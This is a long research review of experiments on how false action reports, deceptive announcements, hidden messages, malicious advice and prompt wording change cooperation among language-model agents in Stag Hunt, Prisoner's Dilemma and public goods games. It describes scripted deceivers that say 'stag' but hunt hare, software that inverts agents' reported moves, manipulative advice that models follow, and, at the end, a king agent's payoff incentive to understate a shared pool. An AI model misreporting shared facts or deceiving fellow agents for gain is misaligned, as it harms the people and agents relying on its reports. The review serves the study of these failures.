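Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found a much weaker link between belief and action. They tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five zero-sum games, including two simplified forms of poker. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in response to a separate prompt, stated what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on an action that was a best response to their stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. When the action did respond to the state of the game, two models beat chance by 17 and 19 points, and the third fell 4 points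 below it.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, both answers continued the same stretch of reasoning. Kingston and colleagues took the two answers from separate prompts that described the opponent differently, and they make no claim about what the models believed internally. Zero-sum games also offer no opportunity to cooperate. Still, the Kingston result is a good reason to count what agents do after a false report instead of asking whether they believed it, because an agent might call a report doubtful in one reply and act on it in the next.

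### How far the prompt alone moves cooperation

Any effect of false reports should be compared with the effects of changes that shouldn't matter. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* measures several of these in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same model, with 30 runs per condition. One change was to the format of the persona, which tells the agent that it is strategic and wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as plain prose, as a descriptive bullet list and as a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the prose version and 23% with the bullet list.

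The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Framing of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Format of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

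The framings presented the same payoffs in standard, moral or risk-related terms. The history appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

Some of the sensitivity to persona format comes from the interaction between agents. Changing the persona from prose to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Each copy reacts to the other's defections, so a modest difference in disposition can grow over ten rounds. With DeepSeek-V3.2, however, interaction reduced the effect of the format change.

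The same team, Ye, Cao and colleagues, had reported similar figures earlier in 2026 in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The team argues in that earlier paper that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. Changing the content of the instructions can matter as much as changing their format. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost all the time.

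Suppose a false report lowers GPT-5.2's cooperation by 15 points, and the prompts in the two conditions differ only in the report. Prompt sensitivity doesn't undermine the conclusion that the report caused the drop, but it does limit how well the result generalizes. With another persona format, the drop might be much larger, or it might disappear because the agents were already defecting most of the time. Comparing a 15-point drop in one paper with a 30-point drop in another is even riskier, because the papers' prompts differ in many ways.

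Reformatting a true history is the closest comparison for a false action report, because both change only the text about earlier rounds. Reformatting never changed cooperation by more than 14 points in these four models. If a false report has a larger effect than that, the change in format is probably not the only cause. A smaller effect needs testing in several formats before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

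## False reports of what other players did

The most direct evidence on false action reports comes from Liu and colleagues' Stag Hunt experiments. They ran games of one, two or four rounds among two, three or five copies of the same model. The seven models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Ernie 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. At the start of a game, the software picks some agents at random to be "corrupted" and inverts every action they choose until the game ends. It leaves the actions of the remaining "honest" agents unchanged.

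### One round, step by step

Suppose a stag hunt among five agents needs three hunters, and the software has picked A, C and D. A "Game Master" message opens the round, and the agents then speak in a fixed order. Each returns an action, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence justification.

Agent A chooses stag with a confidence of 0.9 and writes that stag gives the group its best outcome. The software stores this answer for the researchers, changes the public entry to hare, and calls the same model again to write a justification for hare. It keeps the original confidence score, so B reads that A is very confident about hunting hare. B chooses stag despite the risk. C and D also choose stag, but the software changes both of their public entries to hare. E therefore sees one stag and three hares. Joining would make only two stag hunters, so E chooses hare.

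| Agent | Original choice | Public and executed action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (corrupted) | Stag | Hare | 2 |
| B (honest) | Stag | Stag | 0 |
| C (corrupted) | Stag | Hare | 2 |
| D (corrupted) | Stag | Hare | 2 |
| E (honest) | Hare | Hare | 2 |

Four of the five agents chose stag, which was enough for a successful hunt, but the software executed only one of those choices. Liu and colleagues record the agents' choices as a "pre-flip" success and the executed actions as a "public" failure. The edited reports led E to switch to hare, but that switch didn't cause the failure, because the hunt would have failed even if E had chosen stag.

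If the game continues, every agent reads the edited transcript in the next round, so A sees a choice it didn't make and a reason it didn't give under its own name.

### Why executed success collapses

With five players and three hunters needed, pre-flip and public success are both 97% when one agent in five is corrupted. When four in five are corrupted, pre-flip success falls to 78%, while public success falls to 12%.

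Simple counting explains most of this gap. If all five agents choose stag, the hunt survives two inversions but not three. In general, a group in which everyone chooses stag fails once the corrupted share exceeds

1 − M/N

where N is the number of players and M the number of hunters needed. Here that boundary is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. It would be 20% if the hunt needed four players, and zero if it needed all five. The boundary follows from the rules of the game and would be the same for agents that never read a single report.

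At 80% corruption, a hunt would always fail if every agent chose stag. The 12% of hunts that succeeded required at least two of the four corrupted agents to choose hare, which the software then turned into stag. An experimenter who looked only at executed success would therefore blame distrust for failures that the software would have caused even if every agent had chosen stag.

The type of edit also matters. In a follow-up with three of the models, the software replaced corrupted agents' actions with random ones instead of inverting them. This left about half of the actions unchanged. Executed success in the first round was 82%, compared with 61% under inversion. The difference had disappeared by the third round, although only the four-round games lasted that long.

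### How honest agents responded

Pre-flip success is also a blunt measure of behaviour, because two of the five agents can defect without changing it. The payoffs reveal more. At 80% corruption, the one honest agent in each group earned 1.44 points a round on average. Let s be the share of rounds in which it chose stag, and a the share in which it chose stag and the hunt succeeded. Hare always pays 2 and a successful stag hunt pays 4, so

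2(1 − s) + 4a = 1.44

Only 12.3% of hunts succeeded, so a is at most 0.123 and s is at most 0.52. The honest agent therefore chose hare in at least 48% of rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues report that honest agents' stag choices generally stayed high at low corruption levels. This is a substantial change in behaviour, probably larger than one would infer from the fall in pre-flip success from 97% to 78%.

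It was also a sensible response. The same figures imply that the honest agent earned less than 1 point on average when it chose stag and 2 when it chose hare, so it would have earned more by cooperating less often.

To test whether agents were reacting to the reports, the researchers regressed honest agents' choices on the share of earlier public reports that were of stag. Agents were 49.9 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports were of stag than when none were (95% confidence interval 41.8 to 58.0). On that estimate, an agent that reads three stag reports out of four is about 25 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one that reads one out of four.

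This association doesn't prove that the reports changed anyone's choice. All agents in a group run on the same model and share a history, so a model that favours stag will tend to produce both stag reports and a stag choice from the next agent. An agent's exposure to corruption is better evidence of cause, because the researchers set the number of corrupted agents and the software picked them at random. Agents chose stag less often when they were more exposed (coefficient −0.120, 95% interval −0.213 to −0.026). This estimate pools games of different sizes and thresholds from an unbalanced set of conditions. It also averages the effects of false hare reports and false stag reports, which should be opposite.

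When the regression includes both exposure and the visible share of stag reports, the coefficient on exposure changes from negative to positive (+0.303). Liu and colleagues say that this rules out a causal reading of how the reports pass on the effect of corruption. A likely reason for the reversal is that a group whose agents chose hare can look just as uncooperative as a group whose agents chose stag but had their choices hidden by the software. The next agent is a copy of the same model, so it is more likely to choose stag in the second group.

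Another comparison suggests that agents follow what they can see, at least when corruption is heavy. The researchers predicted each honest agent's choice once from the public reports and once from the hidden original choices. The public reports predicted choices better at 60% and 80% corruption, while the hidden choices were better predictors at 20% and 40%. Agents couldn't see the hidden choices, so the result at low corruption probably means most agents kept choosing stag despite an occasional report of hare.

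The researchers also compared 2,852 choices with the predictions of three simple rules. Each rule estimates how likely the other players are to hunt stag and predicts stag if that estimate is above the threshold implied by the payoffs.

| Rule | Source of the estimate | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Reports in the current round | 82.9% |
| Carryover | Current reports combined with the estimate from earlier rounds | 84.6% |
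| Outcome-weighted | As carryover, with more weight on speakers whose reports had matched the result of the hunt | 85.0% |

These rates are less impressive than they look, because most agents hunt stag when corruption is low and a rule that always predicted stag would also score well there. The differences between the rules are also too small to show much about whether agents keep track of who is reliable.

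Results varied much more across models than across rules. GPT-5.2 matched the rules in 90% to 96% of its choices, while Llama-3.1-8B matched them in only about 62% and showed no clear shift at the threshold. Llama also did worst in the uncorrupted games, averaging 3.56 points, while five of the other six models earned the maximum of 4. Llama's lack of a clear shift could therefore reflect either weak play or insensitivity to what others report, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

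### What a report-only test would need

The software executes the inverted action, so a public report in this experiment correctly states what the agent did, even though the agent chose something else. E was therefore right to believe that three players were hunting hare.

This affects the outcomes more than the agents' choices. E chooses before the software scores the round, so its prompt would be identical if the software falsified only the transcript and executed the original choices. A report-only experiment should therefore produce the same choices in the first round. The outcome would differ, because four agents would hunt successfully and earn 4 points each, while E would earn 2 because it had believed the transcript. The agents' choices could differ only in later rounds, and only if they learned how the earlier hunts had turned out.

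The bigger problem is the missing baseline, which makes it hard to tell whether false reports cause defection. All the uncorrupted games had two players, and every five-player game had at least 20% corruption, so the experiment has no five-player games without corruption to compare against. The existing data could partly fill this gap. In the first round, the second speaker has read exactly one report, and chance decided whether the software had inverted it. Comparing honest second speakers who followed a corrupted agent with those who followed an honest one would isolate the effect of a single inverted report.

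A full test would vary the transcript and the execution separately.

| | Original choices executed | Inverted choices executed |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript shows original choices** | True reports (the baseline) | Reports true of the choice, false of the act |
| **Transcript shows inverted choices** | Reports false of both | Liu and colleagues' experiment |

The bottom-left condition is the report-only test. Its problem is that the payoffs contradict the transcript after the first round. In the example, the transcript would list one stag hunter, but the software would announce a successful hunt. Researchers could withhold the payoffs until the end or falsify them to match. They could also leave the contradiction in place and study whether agents notice it, as long as they analysed those games separately.

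Smaller details also need control. The software should rewrite the justification in every condition, even when the action stays the same, so that only the truth of the report differs. Liu and colleagues fix the speaking order within each game, which makes it hard to separate the effects of an agent's position and of what it has read. Ye and colleagues randomise the order in which they query two players in each round of their Prisoner's Dilemma. A sequential game could do the same with its speakers.

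Liu and colleagues' prompt tells agents that their goal is to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium", which favours stag. It also asks them to consider whether they trust what the others have reported, which invites suspicion before anything suspicious has happened. Both instructions probably affect the agents' choices, since Pal and colleagues found that adding one sentence about maximising points made three models defect almost all the time. The size of the effect of false reports under a neutral prompt is unknown.

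### Noisy moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Noise in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments can also change the moves themselves. Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies in ordinary language, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches, and in some of these, moves had a 10% chance of being swapped. The record showed the moves as actually played, including any swaps.

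The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. The "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The "prose" prompt presented the same dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. The table shows the average points per round when strategies written to be cooperative played one another.

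| Model | Prompt | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o | Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Here too, the swaps themselves caused part of the loss. Two players that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 points at this noise level, 0.11 less than without swaps. Claude's default strategies lost 0.92 points, so most of their loss came from how the programs reacted to swapped moves. They averaged less than the 2.25 points that two players would get by tossing coins. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, the software's edits caused most of the loss. In a long repeated game, each accidental defection can provoke more defections over many rounds.

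Claude's prose strategies lost only 0.13 points. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model understood accidental aggression better in a realistic setting. If so, a task's description could affect how well an agent handles false reports, although this experiment had none.

They also simulated competition among strategies written to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Twelve players repeatedly played one another. After each tournament, the simulation copied one player, favouring high scorers, and removed another at random, until only one disposition was left. When the three dispositions started in equal numbers, noise made an all-aggressive population more likely for both models under all three prompts. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the simulation with the newer models GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini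 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise raised the share of all-aggressive outcomes by 5 to 23 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

The newer result rests on a single set of 75 strategies for each combination. More importantly, no strategy in either study changes during the simulation. Noise changes which strategies score well enough to spread, which is different from making an agent defect. Willis and colleagues suspect that noise helps aggressive strategies because their opponents can no longer tell a deliberate betrayal from an accident. False reports could hide betrayal in the same way, but neither study tested this.

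An older experiment without noise may come closer to false reporting. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Every report was true. But a model would see the same prompts whether its opponent really defected in a random tenth of rounds, or always cooperated while the software misreported the moves and points in a random tenth. Its response to real defection should therefore predict its response to false reports.

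Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was consistently uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. This suggests that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 would tolerate a fairly high rate of false reports of defection, while Llama 3 would tolerate hardly any. But all three models are old, and an opponent that plays at random never retaliates, so the experiment couldn't produce the cycles of retaliation that make false reports so damaging between players who reciprocate.

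Fontana and colleagues also tested the models on the rules, the past moves and the running totals. Accuracy was 80% to 100% on most questions, but Llama 2 was much worse at counting moves and points until the researchers added the totals to its prompt. Misreading an accurate record misinforms a model just as a false record does, so some of the defection in any experiment of this kind may come from the model's own mistakes.

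A false record of an agent's own moves could also matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,000 ten-round games between copies of five commercial models and found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last action than on its partner's. The prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, so some agents may have followed that description and repeated one action throughout. But if agents do rely on their own record, the corrupted agents in the Stag Hunt were misled about both their own moves and other players' moves, and the statistics cover only honest agents.

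### Changing only the history

In *The Memory Curse*, invented records restored cooperation. The researchers changed only the records, not the actual moves. But they changed both players' records at once, so the agents may have become more trusting of their partners, or may have continued what looked like their own habit of cooperating.

No published experiment appears to have done the reverse and added invented defections to an otherwise accurate history without changing the actual moves. *The Memory Curse* offers a hint that some models might keep cooperating anyway. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning and still cooperated at high rates. But these counts don't separate mentions of another player's past defection from mentions of the model's own option to defect.

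The experiment would be simple. Two copies of a model that normally cooperates throughout would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the software would falsely report to one of them that the other had defected once, with the points changed to match. In a second condition, the software would force a real defection and show it to both players. The player told of its partner's defection should first respond the same way in both conditions, since it reads the same text. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that it would usually defect. The partner's response is harder to predict. After a forced defection, the partner can see what provoked the retaliation, but after a false report, it sees a defection with no apparent cause.

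## False announcements, and messages an agent knows it cannot see

An agent that believes a false announcement can soon correct its mistake if the record of past moves is accurate. The record is accurate in El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, so a player that says "stag" but hunts hare can mislead the others only once before they read what it did.

A false announcement can do harm only if announcements influence choices. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this in a four-player Stag Hunt with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Cooperation was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each player could send one word. The conference version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), reports 48.3% instead of 96.7%, and its abstract doesn't explain the change. El Mir and colleagues cite the higher figure. In their own games without a deceiver,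 players hunted stag 89% of the time, and all four did so in 77% of rounds. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but cooperation with messages was far above zero in every case.

Announcements helped less in a game where players gain by defecting. When Madmoun and Lahlou added messages to a public goods game with punishment, contributions rose from 48% to 71% but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions to 100% and also raised payoffs. However, with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns a full token to the contributor for each token contributed, so players lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

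### A player that always says "stag"

El Mir and colleagues first used the same four models, one in each seat, and ran 20 five-round games per condition. In some conditions, the software picked one or two players at random and replaced their models with the script that says "stag" and hunts hare. In another, one deceiver always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the other players hunted stag, in per cent.

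| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One deceiver | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two deceivers | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One deceiver, defecting half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

The false announcement caused no visible defection in the round it arrived. Cooperation fell only in round 2, after the players had read a true report that one of them had hunted hare. To find out whether the lie made matters worse, the researchers would also need games in which the scripted player announces "hare" and hunts hare. An honest announcement would probably have made the others defect in round 1, in which case the lie only delayed their defection.

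El Mir and colleagues report a 0% group success rate with a constant deceiver, which follows from the rule that the group succeeds only if every player hunts stag. Once the other players are sure the deceiver will defect, their best reply is to defect too, so it is surprising that so many kept hunting stag. With one deceiver, they averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have scored by hunting hare.

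The deceiver that defects half the time is a more interesting case, because there the others had something to lose by giving up. If all three had kept hunting stag, half of their hunts would have succeeded and each would have averaged 5 points. In fact they averaged 2.37, which is less than they would have earned from hare alone. But no player could have fixed this by itself. With the deceiver joining half the time, stag pays only if

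10 × 0.5 × p ≥ 3

where p is the chance that both of the other ordinary players hunt stag. This requires p to be at least 0.6, and by round 5 these players were hunting stag only 48% of the time.

El Mir and colleagues say that this deceiver scored 11% more than the others, with 2.64 points a round against their 2.37. The margins of error are about 0.8 and 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The deceiver would have scored 3 points a round by always hunting hare. The result is therefore weak evidence that occasional deception benefits the deceiver.

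The 20 games in each condition also provide less evidence than 20 independent games would. Each model always had the same seat, and the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero. With one constant deceiver, the 20 games are close to repeats of four situations, one for each model that the script could replace. The stated margins of error, such as 7 points either side of the 43% in round 2, are little help in predicting how other models or prompts would have fared.

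### Two responses to betrayal

The 43% is an average over models that behaved in nearly opposite ways. For each game, El Mir and colleagues checked whether an agent hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal. They call a model "Defection-Prone" if it did so in more than half of its games and "Cooperation-Persistent" otherwise. They repeated the experiment with two other line-ups of four models, and then with groups of two to six players. The table shows in how many games each model switched to hare for good, out of those in which it wasn't the deceiver.

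| Model | Line-up 1 | Line-up 2 | Line-up 3 | Group-size tests, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15 | 17 of 17 | 68 of 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 19 | – | 15 of 15 | 40 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 17 of 17 | – | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | – | 13 of 13 | 14 of 14 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 13 | – | – | 2 of 62 |

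The defection-prone models earned 2.42 points a round and the persistent ones 0.45. This gap follows from the classification, because with a constant deceiver in the game, a player earns 3 points when it hunts hare and nothing when it hunts stag. A player that hunts stag in round 1 and hare in the other four averages 2.4 points. An average of 0.45 means hunting hare in only 15% of rounds.

El Mir and colleagues call the persistent models' loss an "alignment tax" because, they argue, cooperative training may make models exploitable. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of training from the effects of model size and architecture. In this game, however, the deceiver doesn't benefit from the others' persistence.

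The classification is stable for Mixtral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but not for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is defection-prone in both four-player line-ups but persistent in the five- and six-player groups, where it switched permanently in 5 of 11 and 5 of 16 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stays in the same class, but its rate falls from 100% to 57%. The larger groups also had a different mix of models, including Llama, which nearly always kept hunting stag and was absent from both of GPT-4o's four-player line-ups. GPT-4o may therefore have been responding to the other models, the group size, or both. The five-player data look incomplete, since the counts add up to 64 when 20 games should give 80.

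GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had betrayed it, in 8 of its 13 games in the second line-up and 4 of its 14 in the third. In one of these games, it treated differences in how the other players had capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty. The classification counts such games as permanent switches, even though the first defection wasn't a reaction to betrayal. Without them, the evidence that GPT-4o defects for good after a betrayal comes from 5 games in the second line-up and 10 in the third.

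A model's response to betrayal also depends on the game. Llama-3.3-70B usually kept hunting stag here, but it usually defected after being exploited in Pal and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, found an even harsher response in the older Llama 3 70B. It cooperated in all 100 runs after mutual cooperation, but in none after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Telling it that it and its neighbours had often cooperated in the past raised cooperation after a partner's defection to only 3%.

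One possible reason for the difference is that the Stag Hunt players received new encouragement every round. In one game, after the deceiver had betrayed the group four times, Qwen noted in its reasoning that one player had consistently hunted hare. It still took the group's repeated cooperative messages as a possible sign of growing trust, and hunted stag again. This is a single example, but it suggests that false announcements can keep a model cooperating even after other players' actions have contradicted them. Researchers could test this by stopping all messages after the first betrayal. If Qwen and Llama then switched to hare, the messages had been sustaining their cooperation.

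Shi and colleagues found some evidence that models read announcements differently. In their mixed groups, some models treated public announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. This led to payoff gaps of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The gaps reflect differences in initial trust, since they appeared before anyone had a record to react to. El Mir and colleagues' two classes may partly reflect the same differences.

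The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. El Mir and colleagues found references to detected betrayal in 88% to 92% of replies from Mixtral and Claude, but in only 16% to 21% from Qwen and Llama. These figures cover all the experiments, including those without a deceiver, and a fifth of the replies come from first rounds, when there was nothing yet to detect. The higher figures must therefore include betrayals that the models only anticipated. Only about a quarter of the replies came after a scripted deceiver had had a chance to defect, so the lower figures don't show that Qwen and Llama missed most of the real betrayals.

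### Knowing that some messages are hidden

Cooperation also collapsed in games where no scripted player lied. El Mir and colleagues limited which announcements each of the four players could read. In a ring, each player reads only its two neighbours' announcements. In a star, the hub player reads everyone's announcements, while the other three read only the hub's. Some groups were told about these limits, while others had the same messages removed without notice. The table shows how often players hunted stag, in per cent.

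| Messages each player can read | Players know the limits | Players don't know |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 100 |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 35 | 100 |
| Mostly the hub's (star) | 24 | 88 |

Players who didn't know about the ring had one message fewer than usual and still cooperated every time, so missing information alone can't explain the 35%. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that a player who knows about the limits starts reasoning about the hidden players, whose intentions it can't read, and chooses the safe option.

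The payoffs make this plausible. A player in the ring that is certain both neighbours will hunt stag should join them if it thinks the hidden player is at least 30% likely to do the same. An outer player in the star that trusts the hub still can't see the messages of two players. If it treats their choices as independent, it should hunt stag only if each is at least 55% likely to do so. Madmoun and Lahlou found no cooperation when players couldn't send messages, so an agent may well expect little cooperation from a player it hasn't heard from. The star also requires more trust than the ring, and cooperation was lower in the star.

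However, the two prompts differed in more than how they described the limits. The prompt for uninformed players also replaced "4 players" with phrases such as "a group of players". Such differences in wording seem to matter, because uninformed players cooperated 18 points more even when nothing was hidden (top row of the table). Cooperation in the ordinary games without a deceiver was in between, at 89%, and the prompt for those games stated the number of players but had no section on visibility. Removing the number therefore seems to have raised cooperation by about 11 points. Adding a statement that all words were visible may have lowered it by 7, although that difference is well within the margin of error.

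These differences are too small to explain the whole effect. The gap between informed and uninformed players is 65 points in the ring and 64 in the star. Subtracting the 18 points that appear with full visibility leaves about 46 in each. This estimate is rough because cooperation can't rise above 100%, but it suggests that most of the gap has another cause.

Knowledge of the limits isn't the only possible cause. The informed players' prompt also told them: "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" The question suggests that cooperating may be dangerous. The sentence before it matters little when every player is visible, so the comparison with full visibility doesn't remove the instruction's effect. El Mir and colleagues may have measured a response to a leading question as much as to hidden messages.

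A third difference is the record of past moves that players saw. For uninformed players, the software removed hidden players' moves from this record. The paper lists this change only for the uninformed condition, so informed players apparently read about every defection. In the ring, one early choice of hare could then have made all three other players wary, whereas in the uninformed version the player opposite would have had no record of it. First-round choices would avoid this problem because there is no history yet, but the paper gives only averages over five rounds. The researchers have published their raw logs, so others could compare the first-round choices.

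A cleaner experiment would keep the number of players and the history the same across conditions and add one sentence at a time. One version would state only that some messages are hidden, and another would add the question about safety. A third could state that the software hides messages at random and that every player faces the same limits, to test whether an innocent explanation restores trust.

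In the informed ring, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, compared with 7% for Mixtral and 8% for DeepSeek. The models divided the same way after a betrayal. El Mir and colleagues argue that the prompt produces the two types, because the division disappears when players don't know about the limits. But those players nearly always hunted stag, so the models had almost no defection to respond to differently.

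El Mir and colleagues also put a constant deceiver into the star network. The other players hunted stag 13% of the time when the deceiver was the hub and 28% when it was an outer player. The paper concludes that deception and restricted visibility multiply each other's effects. Deception alone reduced cooperation from 89% to 50%. The same proportional loss would reduce cooperation from 24% to about 13% in a star whose players know they cannot see every message, which matches the result for a deceiving hub. But a deceiving outer player caused no measurable further loss, assuming the players in that test also knew about the limits.

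Other experiments have found that true information about a group can reduce cooperation. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, told agents which model family each peer belonged to. Groups of nine to 25 agents split into clusters by label and used an average of 55% more tokens to reach a decision. Withholding the labels prevented both effects. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave Stag Hunt players a score for how similar their partner was to them. When the score was below 80%, Claude hunted stag less often than it did with no score. A low score may be a sensible reason for caution, but nothing in the first study's task gave agents a reason to split by family.

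The effect of limited visibility may also depend on the game. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) allowed no messages and varied who could see whose past actions. The shape of the network made no significant difference in games where the players' interests were aligned, but it mattered in every game where they conflicted. El Mir and colleagues' uninformed players cooperated at similar rates whatever the network, which fits the result for aligned interests. Keeping players uninformed might not protect cooperation in a public goods game, where their interests conflict.

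### Warning agents that messages may be false

No published experiment appears to have tested a warning about false announcements in a social dilemma while keeping everything else the same. In theory, a warning alone shouldn't stop a Stag Hunt player from cooperating. Suppose the player thinks a constant deceiver is present with probability w, and everyone will hunt stag if there isn't one. Hunting stag is then worth 10(1 − w) points, which is at least as good as hare if w is at most 0.7. A group could still fail if each player expected the others to take the warning more seriously.

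Experiments on other tasks suggest that warnings do harm. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four, eight or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen, so none could gain by defecting. Even with no malicious agents present, groups running on Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in only 59.1% of games when the prompt said that such agents might exist, compared with 75.4% under the other prompt. Most failures in the study occurred because groups ran out of time, not because they settled on a wrong number.

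The second prompt states that there are no malicious agents and urges agents to trust one another, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as not mentioning malicious agents at all. The 16-point difference is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and without a neutral prompt we cannot tell how much of it the warning caused.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of warning models about bad advice. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 had the right answer and gave them either helpful or malicious advice. In some runs, the prompt warned the models that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and told them to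 follow it only if they believed it was correct.

| Advice | Success without warning | Change with warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | – |
| Malicious | 31% | +18.1 points |
| Helpful | 91% | −15.6 points |

On these averages, the warning improves results only if more than 46% of the advice is malicious. If nine in ten advisers are honest, the warning lowers the success rate by about 12 points. Under malicious advice, it raised success by at least 25 points in the web and shopping tasks, but by less than 1 point in the coding task. There were only 24 tasks, and none was a social dilemma, so the 46% figure illustrates the trade-off but is not an estimate of the break-even point in a Stag Hunt.

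The models followed bad advice even though they were able to judge it. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. As in Kingston and colleagues' games, the models' actions didn't match their stated judgements well. The researchers therefore built a procedure that makes the decision depend on the judgement. One prompt extracts the action that the adviser recommends, another rates that action without showing the adviser's wording, and a third asks what the agent would do without advice. The software then weighs the two actions, giving the recommended one more weight if the adviser's suggestions have rated well. This gained 36.4 points under malicious advice and lost 17.2 under helpful advice, so it helps overall once about a third of the advice is malicious.

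The wording of a warning probably also matters. A warning about mistakes, like the one that got GPT-4 to resume cooperating in Akata and colleagues' study, gives an agent a reason to forgive a recorded defection, while a warning about malicious players gives it a reason to defect sooner. An experiment could add each warning to El Mir and colleagues' prompt and run games with and without a deceiver. The games without a deceiver would show how much each warning reduces cooperation among honest agents.

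Some researchers have tried filtering messages instead of warning about them. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of prompted agents could fail to agree even when malicious agents made up less than a third of the group, a level at which classical algorithms can guarantee agreement. Adding filters from those algorithms restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. This works because a group can settle on a number while ignoring a few of its members. That isn't possible in a Stag Hunt that needs every player, because the group would still be one hunter short after identifying the deceiver.

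## False reports about a shared resource

A false figure for the size of a shared pool can mislead an agent without making it distrust anyone. In Borah's game, the three peasants rely on the king to tell them the size of the pool, and the king has a reason to understate it.

### What a low figure is worth to the king

Suppose the peasants have left R units in the pool. If the king takes x of them, its payoff for the round is

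x/3 + (R − x)/4 = R/4 + x/12

Each extra unit the king takes adds a twelfth of a point, so within a single round it does best by taking everything. Taking everything earns R/3 points, modestly more than the R/4 from taking nothing, but it also ends the game. Over twelve rounds, a king that takes 15 units a round earns 240 points if the peasants do the same. A king that takes all 75 remaining units in the first round earns 25 points and nothing afterwards.

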